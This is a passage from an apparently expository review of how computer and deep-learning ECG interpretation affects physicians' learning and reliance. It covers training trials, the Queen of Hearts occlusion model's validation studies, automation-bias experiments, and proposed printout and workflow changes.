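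A resident who treats the computer's reading as an answer key will also learn some of its mistakes. Random mistakes would mostly just confuse a learner, but a rule-based program repeats its errors. For example, it prints "atrial fibrillation" whenever early beats make the rhythm irregular and it cannot find the P waves. A resident who sees this often enough may come to accept irregularity as sufficient evidence of atrial fibrillation and stop looking for P waves. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) uses the term "mis-skilling" for acquiring a distorted ability from a machine's errors.

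The same paper uses "never-skilling" to mean failing to develop an ability because a machine does the work that would normally teach it. Some clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) feared this would happen to junior doctors, who might "stop practising interpretation" if software simply supplied diagnoses. Others thought software could teach, for instance by highlighting the part of the tracing that led to its conclusion, which a conventional printout does not do.

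In a survey cited in GE HealthCare's *The ECG*, nearly three-quarters of internal medicine residents lacked confidence in reading ECGs, and 30% said they often relied on automated readings. Relying on these readings is reasonable for someone who reads ECGs poorly, but it may also deprive that person of practice.

It is uncertain how much learners need to attempt a tracing before they see the answer. Baker, Adams and colleagues found in *Improving Medical Student ECG Interpretation Skills With Spaced Repetition Quizzes* that repeated quizzes helped students retain their skill. In *Daily Quiz-Based Microlearning Program to Support Electrocardiogram Interpretation Training for Medical Students* (2025), students improved slightly over six weeks of daily quizzes. But students who took part more did not seem to improve more, and the study had no control group.

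A much larger trial provides some evidence that an attempt is not essential. In *EDUCATE*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,206 health professionals to a bank of practice questions, lectures, both or neither. Everyone took a test of 30 ECGs at the start and another test four months later.

| | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Question bank | 11.4 |
| Lectures | 9.8 |
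| Both | 11.0 |
| Neither | 0.8 |

The three teaching groups did not differ significantly. If attempting a tracing first made a large difference, the question-bank group should have clearly outperformed the lecture group. But the lecture group may have practised at work, and 28% of those who enrolled in the trial did not finish it.

### Tests after the help has gone

To measure how computer readings affect learning, researchers would have to train some people with the readings and others without them, then test everyone without the readings, preferably weeks later. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for ECGs.

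Most trials of ECG teaching have not tested how printed computer readings affect learning. *Physician Training for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2022) reviewed 59 studies with 17,251 participants. Its pooled comparisons include computer-based against face-to-face teaching and individual against group study, but not training with and without printed readings. Two later trials tested visual teaching methods. Scherff, Kääb and colleagues (2025), in *EYE-ECG2*, randomly assigned 94 medical students to ordinary training with or without a video of an expert's eye movements and commentary. Sung, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Learning in Electrocardiography Training for Medical Residents*, assigned 76 first-year residents to a lecture, to drawing ECGs, or to drawing them in a flipped classroom, where learners study the material before the session.

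Two earlier experiments on automation bias could provide a first estimate. Half of the Brno fellows read the 100 tracings with a proposed diagnosis and then, four weeks later, without one. If they repeated the deliberately wrong diagnoses in the second reading more often than the fellows who began unaided made the same errors, they had probably learned them from the proposals. Pilbery's paramedics also reread some tracings without the computer's message at least two weeks after seeing it. Neither experiment was designed to teach, and participants could have remembered cases because the tracings were the same both times.

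The closest experiments come from medical imaging. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants looked for cancer in a series of cases. One group had full AI assistance, including the diagnostic features, on the first 15 cases and none after that. On later cases, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had AI. A third group, which had seen only highlighted nodules and a probability of cancer, scored 82.4%, so its gain was about half as large. An ordinary ECG printout offers even less than the third group's assistance, since it does not mark where on the tracing to look.

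The participants took that test straight after the aided cases, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. An immediate gain may not persist. In the randomized trial *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource*, ultrasound residents took a short course taught with varying AI readings of thyroid images. They were more accurate than the control group immediately afterwards, but the trial did not establish an advantage in accuracy at four weeks. Teachers also guided the residents' reasoning, so even the immediate gain may not have come from the AI output.

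Other imaging studies are favourable but hard to apply to this question:

- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes a trial of breast ultrasound training in which residents who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, compared with 54 for those an expert taught and 38 for those who studied alone. Only 12 residents took part, divided among the three groups.
- In a pilot for *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), trainees who learned with AI detected 67.6% to 71.8% of clefts over four exams, while conventionally trained ones detected 55.2% to 63.3%. These exams reused the same 200 cases, although the advantage also appeared on 100 random ones. The trainees had another round of training before each exam, so the exams did not measure what remained after a long period without AI.

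Wrong information may affect beginners more than correct information does. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports a randomized trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. The students had the explanation in front of them when they answered. It would be worse if they still believed a false explanation a month later, but the reported results do not cover that.

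The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a survey by Xin and colleagues that followed 372 senior medical students through their clinical rotations, where they used AI tools under supervision for 12 months. But the students rated their own critical thinking, and self-ratings can rise faster than skill, as comfort did in Buffalo.

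Experienced physicians may also lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, cites a colonoscopy study in which physicians working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomization, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. According to the review, the size and duration of such effects are unknown. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

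A before-and-after study of this kind would be difficult for conventional ECG software because hospitals have used it for decades, and few still have physicians who have never worked with it. Researchers would have to create the comparison by hiding the computer's reading.

### A trial during a rotation

A trial could do this while residents are on a cardiology or emergency rotation. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three conditions:

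- **Hidden:** residents interpret each ECG without ever seeing the computer's text.
- **Visible:** the text is on the tracing from the start, as it is now.
- **Delayed:** the text appears once the resident has entered an interpretation.

All three groups would get the same teaching and the same corrections from cardiologists. A supervising physician would see every full printout, and any warning of a heart attack would reach the treating team at once, so patients would keep the software's protection. Residents on one ward tend to discuss the same tracings, so assigning whole rotation groups would be safer than assigning individuals.

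Everyone would then read new ECGs without the computer's text, at the end of the rotation and again about three months later. Krasne, Stevens and colleagues, in *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, used a suitable format for an online course of 415 tracings, with 30 additional ECGs for each of three tests: before the course, after it and following a delay. The comparisons between groups would answer different questions:

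| Result on the later test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Delayed group better than hidden group | The software's feedback helps residents learn |
| Delayed group better than visible group | Residents learn more if they try before seeing the text |
| Hidden group better than visible group | The present arrangement hinders learning |

The test should include tracings that the software typically misreads, such as sinus rhythm with early beats and small P waves. If the visible group called these atrial fibrillation more often than the hidden group did, even without the computer's reading on the page, its residents would have learned the software's mistake. This might not show in an average score, because the same residents could have improved on the tracings the software reads well. Confidence ratings would show whether residents were less sure of the answers they got wrong.

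The trial would have to be large. Scores in Buffalo had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 60 residents per group to detect a 10-point difference, and about 240 to detect 5 points (at 80% power and 5% significance). If 28% dropped out, as in the trial by Kashou and colleagues, they would need to recruit about 330 per group to detect 5 points, and more if they assigned whole rotation groups instead of individual residents. A longer test or an adjustment for starting scores would reduce these numbers, but one residency programme would still be too small.

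### What teachers and professional bodies recommend

American professional bodies agree that residents should learn to read ECGs. Kaye and colleagues cite recommendations from the American College of Physicians and the residency accreditation body, and advice from the two main cardiology societies to teach at the bedside. There is no consensus on the best teaching method, and the evidence for numerical targets, such as the cardiology societies' 500 supervised readings, is weak. The 2003 review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found that most standards rested on expert consensus and that no minimum number had an evidence base.

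Teaching a systematic way of reading has better support. *Proposed In-Training Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competencies for Undergraduate and Postgraduate Trainees*, which two international ECG societies endorse, recommends this but states that no particular sequence of steps has proved best. In the 2022 meta-analysis, eight studies that compared ways of reading favoured the more systematic ones by an average of 0.92 standard deviations. On a test like Buffalo's, that would be roughly 18 percentage points. Computer-based teaching had an advantage over face-to-face teaching of only 0.23 standard deviations, or about 4 points.

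The Buffalo programme consisted of seven monthly half-hour sessions led by cardiology fellows. Residents' average score rose from 60.9% before the programme to 74.5% afterwards, but they attended only about two sessions on average. An hour of teaching is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The residents also had seven more months of experience, and different people may have answered the two anonymous questionnaires. The number of cardiology rotations predicted accuracy better than attendance did, which is consistent with the advice to teach at the bedside but does not prove that the rotations improved accuracy.

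Feedback based on what happened to patients avoids teaching physicians the software's errors. In *Sharing and Teaching Electrocardiograms to Minimize Infarction (STEMI)* (2021), emergency physicians received weekly feedback on ECGs, including subtle signs of a blocked artery. The time from ECG to activation of the catheterization laboratory fell by 20 minutes, without more activations for patients who had no responsible blockage. The study measured performance at work rather than reading skill, but that performance is closer to what matters for patients.

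*From Tracings to Thinking* (Solano, 2026), a commentary for the British Cardiovascular Society, recommends protected teaching time, explicit feedback, repeated standardised tests, and having consultants explain their reasoning aloud while they read. The results of Kashou and colleagues support organised teaching in general. Solano also suggests AI feedback as a supplement, but supports this with a review of how well AI interprets ECGs. An accurate program can still teach badly, for example if residents read its answer before they look at the tracing.

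## Reliance on deep-learning electrocardiogram models

Most experiments on how physicians respond to computer readings used output from rule-based programs or made-up statements in the same style. Hospitals can now buy deep-learning models, which reach a diagnosis without written criteria. At least one detects blocked arteries considerably better than older software, but a physician who doubts its answer has no rule to check it against.

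### How a network learns from labelled ECGs

Developers start with thousands of ECGs and a label for each, such as "blocked artery" or "no blocked artery". The network is a long formula that turns the voltages of one ECG into a single number between 0 and 1. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. These are random at first, so the first outputs are useless. A typical training program improves them in four steps:

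1. It runs an ECG through the network. The early layers slide short filters along each lead, multiplying neighbouring voltages by weights and adding up the results. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 3 for the rising voltages 0, 1, 3 and gives 0 for the flat voltages 2, 2, 2, so it responds to slopes. Later layers combine such results into larger patterns, and the last one converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
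2. It compares the output with the label and calculates a penalty. A common penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the artery was blocked, an output of 0.2 costs 1.61 and an output of 0.8 costs only 0.22.
3. It works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, then moves each weight a little in the better direction.
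4. It repeats this with the other ECGs, many times over, until the results on a separate set of ECGs stop improving.

The developers then choose a cut-off above which the software reports the diagnosis, and test the finished model on new patients.

In a rule-based program, someone has written down that a Q wave must be wider than 30 milliseconds, and a physician can measure the wave. In a network, whatever corresponds to that rule is spread over thousands of weights. Developers don't have to decide in advance which features matter, so the network can use patterns that nobody has named. *Augmentation or erosion* warns that models may also rely on misleading shortcuts in their training data. If most of the recordings of patients with blocked arteries came from one hospital, for example, a network might learn to recognise that hospital's machines.

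A network trained on labels from cardiologists' readings will tend to reproduce their mistakes, while one trained on labels from examinations of the coronary arteries can in principle become more accurate than the cardiologists.

### The Queen of Hearts

The PMcardio OMI model, nicknamed Queen of Hearts, comes from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. It accepts a photograph of a paper ECG, which other software first converts back into voltages. It uses 2.5 seconds from each lead, about as much as a physician sees on a standard printout, and does not use the patient's age, sex or symptoms.

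To build the model described in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*, Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients suspected of having an actual or threatened heart attack. The labels came from examinations of the coronary arteries and from two physicians with expertise in occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers. The first part of the network, with about 60,000 weights, analyses each lead separately, and the second, with about 150,000, combines the leads.

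The team then tested the model on 2,263 hospital visits, 489 of them for an OMI. They tried two cut-offs, one chosen for the best overall balance and a higher one to match the specificity of the STEMI criteria.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | OMIs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, cut-off 0.11 | 80.6% | 93.7% | 95 | 111 |
| Model, cut-off 0.60 | 65.8% | 97.5% | 167 | 45 |
| Two OMI experts | 73.0% | 95.7% | 132 | 77 |
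| STEMI criteria | 32.5% | 97.7% | 330 | 41 |

This is the source of the often-quoted claim that the model detects 66% of OMIs and the STEMI criteria detect 33%, both at a specificity of 97.7%. Strictly, 97.7% is the specificity of the criteria, but the model gave only four more false alarms.

The two experts compared with the model, Smith and Meyers, had also labelled training ECGs and both hold shares in the company, so the comparison is less independent than it looks. But the correct answers in the test came from the patients' arteries and blood tests, so the model could not score well merely by agreeing with the experts. The definition of OMI also included some arteries with good flow that physicians had reopened urgently. When the team counted only arteries with little or no flow, the model's sensitivity at the lower cut-off rose to 87.5% and its specificity fell to 86.9%.

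The version that Karim and colleagues tested on "normal" ECGs outputs "OMI" or "Not OMI" with a high, mid or low confidence rating. The rating was not a reliable indicator of errors. The model missed the heart attack on the first ECG of eight patients, and six of those readings were "Not OMI" with high confidence.

### Validation in ordinary emergency patients

The largest test so far is *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence Electrocardiogram Model*, published in August 2026. It covers 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments, of whom 467 (1.9%) had an OMI. The researchers applied the model, the STEMI criteria and the rule-based Glasgow program to the same ECGs:

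| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| Glasgow program's statements | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| STEMI criteria | 23% | 98% | 17% |

The model was clearly better than the older software, but it still missed 224 of the 467 heart attacks with a blocked artery (OMI). Ambulances had already taken many patients with an obvious STEMI straight to a catheterization laboratory or cardiac unit, so the remaining cases were harder than usual. About half of the model's 480 alarms were false by the OMI standard, but 133 of those 237 patients had a heart attack without a blocked artery. The other 104 (22% of all alarms) had no heart attack. The Glasgow program is at some disadvantage here because its makers did not design it to find OMI. Three of the study's authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, but the company did not fund the study,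 and its staff did not know the patients' diagnoses when they ran the model.

Two of the patients show how the programs can disagree. A 68-year-old woman had an OMI that did not meet the STEMI criteria. The Glasgow program printed a statement about early repolarization, while the model gave 0.93, far above its cut-off of 0.5. For a 62-year-old man with an OMI, the Glasgow program printed "consider acute infarct", while the model gave 0.49, a negative result.

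The model's high outputs overstated the chance of a blocked artery in the Swedish patients, so an output of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance. By the study's counts, 218 patients had an output above 0.95, and 158 of them (72%) had an OMI. (The same table gives the percentage as 57.5%, which does not match the counts.) Such a gap is expected when a model is used on patients who are less likely to have the condition. About 23% of the visits in the original training set were for an OMI, compared with 1.9% of the Swedish patients. If an output of 0.95 meant exactly a 95% probability of an OMI in the training set, the same evidence would mean a probability of about 55% in the Swedish patients.

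*An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on ECGs from 304 patients in Houston for whom physicians had already called the catheterization team. The model was negative for 86 of the 118 patients without an occlusion myocardial infarction, but also for 20 of the 186 patients who had one. If physicians had cancelled the procedure whenever the model was negative, they would have delayed treatment for about one patient with a blocked artery for every four unnecessary procedures they avoided.

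The share of the model's answers that were wrong differs greatly between the three groups:

| | Patients with an OMI | "OMI" was wrong | "Not OMI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, cut-off 0.60 | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Swedish chest-pain patients | 1.9% | 49% | 0.9% |
| Houston, catheterization team already called | 61% | 16% | 19% |

A physician in a general emergency department can therefore trust a negative answer much more than a positive one. In Houston, however, almost one in five negative answers was wrong. The model correctly rejected only nine of the 16 false alarms there that followed a cardiac arrest, and five of the 14 in which the ST changes had no clear explanation. But it rejected 15 of the 17 that involved a thickened left ventricle, which often raises the ST segment.

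Smaller studies give similarly mixed figures. In a US registry of suspected STEMIs, the model identified 94% of patients with a heart attack and a blocked artery, and gave a negative result for 80% of those without a heart attack, according to *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026). But the model's sensitivity on the first ECG was only 58% in a study of high-risk patients without ST elevation by Carvalho and colleagues, cited in *PMcardio‐Assisted ECG Interpretation in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome*.

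Al-Zaiti and colleagues trained a competing model on the ECGs of 4,026 ambulance patients with chest pain. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (2026) reports that at two new sites the model had an area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for clinicians and 0.75 for commercial ECG software. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a blocked artery gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

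### Trials and approval

These studies were all retrospective, so the model's answers could not affect anyone's treatment. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (2026), also retrospective, describes its favourable results as an incremental step, not definitive evidence that patients benefit.

Powerful Medical (2025) announced positive results from a randomized trial in October 2025 and cited the design of DIFOCCULT-3. The cardiologists in that trial did not rely on AI alone, so its results cannot show how much the model contributed or what the cardiologists did when the model was wrong.

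In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the model through its De Novo procedure for new types of device without an approved predecessor. Powerful Medical (2026) describes it as the first authorised AI for detecting acute heart attacks that need a cardiologist's urgent review. The FDA had earlier given the model a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up its assessment. When Powerful Medical announced that designation, it stressed the model's value where no specialist is immediately available, but the person who receives the model's answer there may be the least able to judge it.

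### The Siena experiment

An experiment at the University Hospital of Siena tested physicians with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) and *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) report different parts of the results. Twenty-five cardiology residents and 19 specialists read 20 ECGs with short case descriptions. The AI was fictitious, and its diagnosis was right on 14 ECGs and wrong on six (30%). The first five diagnoses were all right so that participants would not distrust the AI from the start.

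The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. The other saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, as with an ordinary printout. Both groups then received a written explanation of the AI's diagnosis and could revise their answers.

| Correct answers | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
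|---|---|---|
| Own diagnosis first, before any advice | 45% | 66% |
| Own diagnosis first, after the AI's diagnosis | 63% | 68% |
| Own diagnosis first, after the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| AI's diagnosis from the start | 83% | 82% |
| AI's diagnosis from the start, after the explanation | 82% | 82% |

In the group that began unaided, less experienced readers scored almost as well as more experienced ones once both had the AI's advice. The experienced readers hardly improved, and would have scored slightly higher, at 70%, by copying the AI every time.

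The group with the AI's diagnosis from the start did much better, which surprised the researchers. These averages combine ECGs with right and wrong advice, but they imply a minimum accuracy on those with wrong advice. Readers who were correct on all 14 ECGs with right advice would have scored only 70% from those alone, so to reach 82% they must have been correct on at least 40% of the ECGs with wrong advice.

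This minimum holds only if every reader finished. With 20 ECGs and two or three answers on each, the 44 readers should have given 2,180 answers, but the papers report 1,352 responses. If that number covers all the answers, many readers skipped cases or stopped early. The first five diagnoses shown were all correct, so anyone who stopped early saw advice that was right more often than the intended 70%, which could explain part of the high scores. The two groups may also have differed in skill despite the random assignment, which can't be checked because nobody in the second group read the ECGs unaided.

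The Brno results give another reason for caution. Half of the proposals there were false. If 30% had been false, as in Siena, the cardiology fellows would have scored about 72%, which is closer to the score of the Siena group that began unaided than to that of the group that had the AI's diagnosis from the start.

### Explanations that are wrong

Developers often hope that explanations will help physicians recognise a model's errors. Powerful Medical says showing which parts of an ECG most influence its model helps physicians understand and trust the findings. But this trust is useful only if physicians trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

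The Siena explanations were a stringent test of this. A cardiologist had written them, although participants believed the AI had. Eight of the 20 were incorrect or partly irrelevant. All the explanations for the five simplest ECGs were correct, but four of the six for the hardest ECGs were wrong.

Readers did not rate the correct explanations significantly higher than the incorrect ones (p = 0.40), and the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. But in the group that began unaided, the explanations made readers more likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis when they had been wrong and it was right, and more likely to give up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. These effects can offset each other, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged even though the explanations add new errors.

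Because the explanation always came after the AI's diagnosis, some readers may simply have used the extra step to reconsider. A group given the extra step without an explanation would have shown how much that mattered.

Trust in AI rose significantly among the less experienced readers during the experiment, but not among the more experienced ones. Readers who rated the explanations highly tended to end with more trust (correlation 0.71). They also tended to change more answers from wrong to right (0.52), and perhaps more from right to wrong (0.39, which could be due to chance).

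In a companion experiment, Cabitza and colleagues had 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Radiologists who first made their own diagnosis and then received the AI's were correct on 84% to 85% of scans, depending on their expertise. When a coloured map also showed the areas that had supposedly influenced the AI, they were correct on only 73% to 80%. With so few radiologists, that difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations protect against errors.

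### Other kinds of AI assistance

Some studies of "AI-assisted" ECG reading do not test reliance on a diagnosis. The system that Guo and colleagues tested in Tianjin supplied clinical information, not a diagnosis, so it had no diagnostic error rate. The doctors' improvement on the ten life-threatening diagnoses could have been due to chance.

Physicians may also ignore good advice from language models. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The review also notes that training in AI literacy did not stop physicians from being misled by a language model's errors. Both findings come from written cases, in which a physician can check the model's argument against the facts provided. With an electrocardiogram, the physician may be unable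 to tell whether the model has described the tracing accurately.

### Why reliance may differ from that on older software

Physicians get less practice at catching a program's mistakes when it makes fewer of them. In the Swedish emergency departments, about three-quarters of the Glasgow program's heart attack alarms were false by the OMI standard, compared with half of those from the Queen of Hearts model. Physicians who often find false alarms learn to check the program's alarms, and may check less as false alarms become rarer.

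Physicians' greater trust in a more accurate model can cancel out the benefit of its fewer errors. Suppose an older program misreads ten of every 100 ECGs and physicians accept four of the ten errors. A newer model misreads only five, but physicians trust it more and accept four of the five. The same number of errors reach patients. Physicians would probably also accept more of the newer model's correct readings, so patients could still be better off.

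Without written criteria, physicians have one less way to catch an error. If a rule-based program prints "atrial fibrillation" and the physician finds regular P waves, the reading is wrong. If the Queen of Hearts model flags an OMI and the physician can find no sign of one, either the model is wrong or it has detected something too subtle for that physician to see. Herman and colleagues suggest that the network's performance may come partly from identifying new ECG patterns. The better it is at identifying them, the less a physician's failure to find signs of an OMI counts as evidence that the model is wrong.

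Physicians can still learn where a model is weak. In the original test, the Queen of Hearts' sensitivity fell to 58% on ECGs with a QRS complex of 120 milliseconds or more. QRS duration appears on every printout, so a physician who knows about this weakness has good reason to distrust a negative result for such a patient, even without knowing how the network reached it.

Some newer models predict conditions that physicians cannot see on an ECG. One from Bunkerhill Health detects weak heart function, defined as a left ventricle that pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, reports that the model has FDA clearance and that Medicare pays about $136 for this type of assessment. Another model, from Tempus, checks for signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Clears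 AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, reports that it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

A cardiologist cannot overread these results in the usual sense. Checking them requires another test, such as an ultrasound of the heart or, for the lung arteries, a catheter in the right side of the heart. That test will usually expose a false alarm, though it costs money and, with a catheter, carries some risk. A false negative is more dangerous because it may lead the physician not to order the test. Tempus instructs physicians to interpret the result together with the patient's symptoms, history and other tests. To measure reliance on such a model, researchers would have to count the tests that physicians order or omit, because comparing physicians' readings of the tracing would not show it.

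### Comparing reliance on the two kinds of software

None of these studies directly compares how much physicians rely on rule-based and deep-learning software. The Swedish researchers ran both on the same ECGs, but only to compare their accuracy. The other experiments differ too much for their results to provide this comparison. When the advice was wrong, the minimum share of correct answers in Siena was 40%, close to the 41.66% for the cardiology fellows in Brno, but the Siena readers had case descriptions, some were specialists, and fewer of the suggestions they received were false.

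For a direct comparison, researchers could show physicians the same wrong diagnoses on the same tracings, telling half that the diagnoses came from a conventional program and half that they came from an AI model. Any difference in agreement would be due to what physicians believe about the software. A second experiment could use the programs' real errors to test whether the AI model's are harder to catch. The Swedish ECGs would be suitable because they include tracings that only one of the two programs misread, such as those of the 68-year-old woman and the 62-year-old man.

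## Changes to the printout and the workflow that might reduce errors

Several proposed changes are meant to keep the software's errors from affecting patients without improving its accuracy, by changing what the physician sees or adding a check. Few researchers have tested them in the situation that matters most, when a physician reads an ECG with a wrong computer diagnosis beside it.

| Change to what the physician sees or does | Task in the main test | Computer's advice in that test |
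|---|---|---|
| Reading the tracing before the text | ECGs | Wrong on 30% of ECGs |
| Several candidate diagnoses | ECGs | Based on the reader's own annotations |
| A percentage for certainty | ECGs | Invented percentages |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Treating respiratory failure | Mostly wrong where withheld |
| Marking part of the tracing | ECGs | Always right |
| A checklist | ECGs | None |

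### Reading the tracing before the computer's text

The simplest change is to hide the computer's text until the physician has entered an interpretation. The text then can't influence the physician's first reading, and any disagreement between the two is a reason to reread the electrocardiogram. In the interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a few of the 23 British clinicians said they already use the text mainly to compare it with their own findings.

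In the Siena experiment, readers who saw the AI's diagnosis of an ECG from the start did much better than those who first made their own. This result goes against the proposal that readers make their own diagnosis first. But the groups may have differed in skill, and the averages do not show whether diagnosing first protected readers when the AI was wrong.

In Tsai's trial, seeing a wrong computer reading raised residents' agreement with it by 33 percentage points. This suggests that interpreting the electrocardiogram before seeing the computer's reading could at best remove that increase. To remove all of it, residents would have to keep their own answer whenever it differed from the computer's, but they would then also lose the 15 points of accuracy they gained from correct readings.

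The change would also slow physicians down. Physicians in the experiments by Hillson and Brailer read ECGs 25% to 28% faster with the text, and they would probably lose much of that advantage if they had to interpret every tracing unaided first. A hospital would also want a warning of a heart attack to appear at once. Exempting these warnings is sensible, but it leaves physicians exposed to the false readings that lead to the fastest treatment. One junior doctor in the British interviews described being "terrified" when the machine printed "STEMI" and the doctor could not find one on the tracing.

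### Several diagnoses, or a percentage

Cairns and colleagues tested a system in which the reader annotates the tracing before seeing any suggested diagnoses. A rule-based program then compares the annotations with diagnostic criteria and lists the diagnoses that fit. In a trial with 375 interpretations, accuracy was 8.7% higher than with conventional reading, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

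The program works from the reader's annotations, so it does not pass on a machine's measurement errors, but it also can't make up for a P wave the reader has overlooked. When it offered seven suggestions, readers were right 70% of the time. This does not show that seven suggestions are better than three, because the tracings that produced long lists may have differed from the others. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the structured annotation. The Brno fellows did well with four proposals, but their lists always included the right diagnosis, which a real list will sometimes omit.

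Printouts could include a percentage to show how far to trust a single diagnosis. They already contain words such as "possible" and "consider", but Knoery and colleagues note that nobody knows how these affect readers. In their survey, a high percentage made clinicians less accurate. However, the survey was not a fair test, because the team chose the percentages at random within a low, medium or high band. The team classified the percentage as misleading in 1,086 readings and right in 906, so readers could not have learned much from it.

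A useful percentage has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 readings printed with "70%" are right. Knoery and colleagues suggest calculating it from the prevalence of the disease, the program's record on that finding, the noise in the recording and the placement of the electrodes. Prevalence would make a large difference. In the earlier example of one program in two settings, "atrial fibrillation" would be printed with 96% on the cardiac ward and 29% at the screening clinic, so the clinic's physicians would have good reason to look for P waves. But somebody would have to supply and update local figures, and a machine moved from the ward to the clinic would print the wrong percentage until they did.

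Clearer wording might also help. Katoh and colleagues' task force complains that printouts present clinical diagnoses and descriptions of the waves as if they were equally important. For a slight abnormality in lead V1 or V2, a machine may print "Brugada syndrome suspected". Because the syndrome carries a risk of sudden death, this can send a healthy person to a specialist at once. For a similar tracing, the machine may print only "incomplete right bundle branch block". The task force wants software that reliably distinguishes these findings and explains their clinical significance, but it did not test whether such explanations change what physicians do.

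### Withholding doubtful readings

Software could also print only the measurements when the diagnosis is uncertain. Some programs already do this for poor recordings, including recordings of some of the missed STEMIs that Iftikhar and colleagues describe.

Hiding a reading removes the benefit if it was right and the harm if it was wrong. By the break-even points calculated earlier, hiding a group of readings raises average accuracy only if more than 64% of them (Tsai's trial) or 36% (Madrid) are wrong. The screening clinic's readings of atrial fibrillation were wrong often enough to meet both thresholds. Hiding most other kinds of reading would not raise average accuracy unless the software could pick out its likely errors and hide only those.

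This calculation assumes that physicians who know the computer has withheld its advice behave like physicians who never had such advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption, though not on ECGs. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases, which included laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none.

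The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For the second part, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead them, about 89% of which were wrong. The results for those predictions were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
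|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decision correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The rise from 31% to 42% was unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be. The paper does not report a test of the difference between 50% and 55%.

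Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed the condition was absent, although they had to tick a box confirming that a missing prediction did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Both could happen with an ECG printout that names a conduction delay but omits an uncertain diagnosis of heart attack. Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

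The result is uncertain in other ways. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. More importantly, the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which advice to withhold. Software on a ward would not have those diagnoses, so it would hide more good advice and show more bad advice.

### Marking the tracing without naming a diagnosis

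Software could also highlight the relevant part of the tracing and leave the diagnosis to the physician. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell Me or Show Me?* with 23 physicians at the University Hospital of Würzburg. Each read three ECGs without help, three with the relevant segments marked and three with a written diagnosis, while a camera tracked their eyes.

| | ECG only | Segments marked | Diagnosis written |
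|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time spent on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

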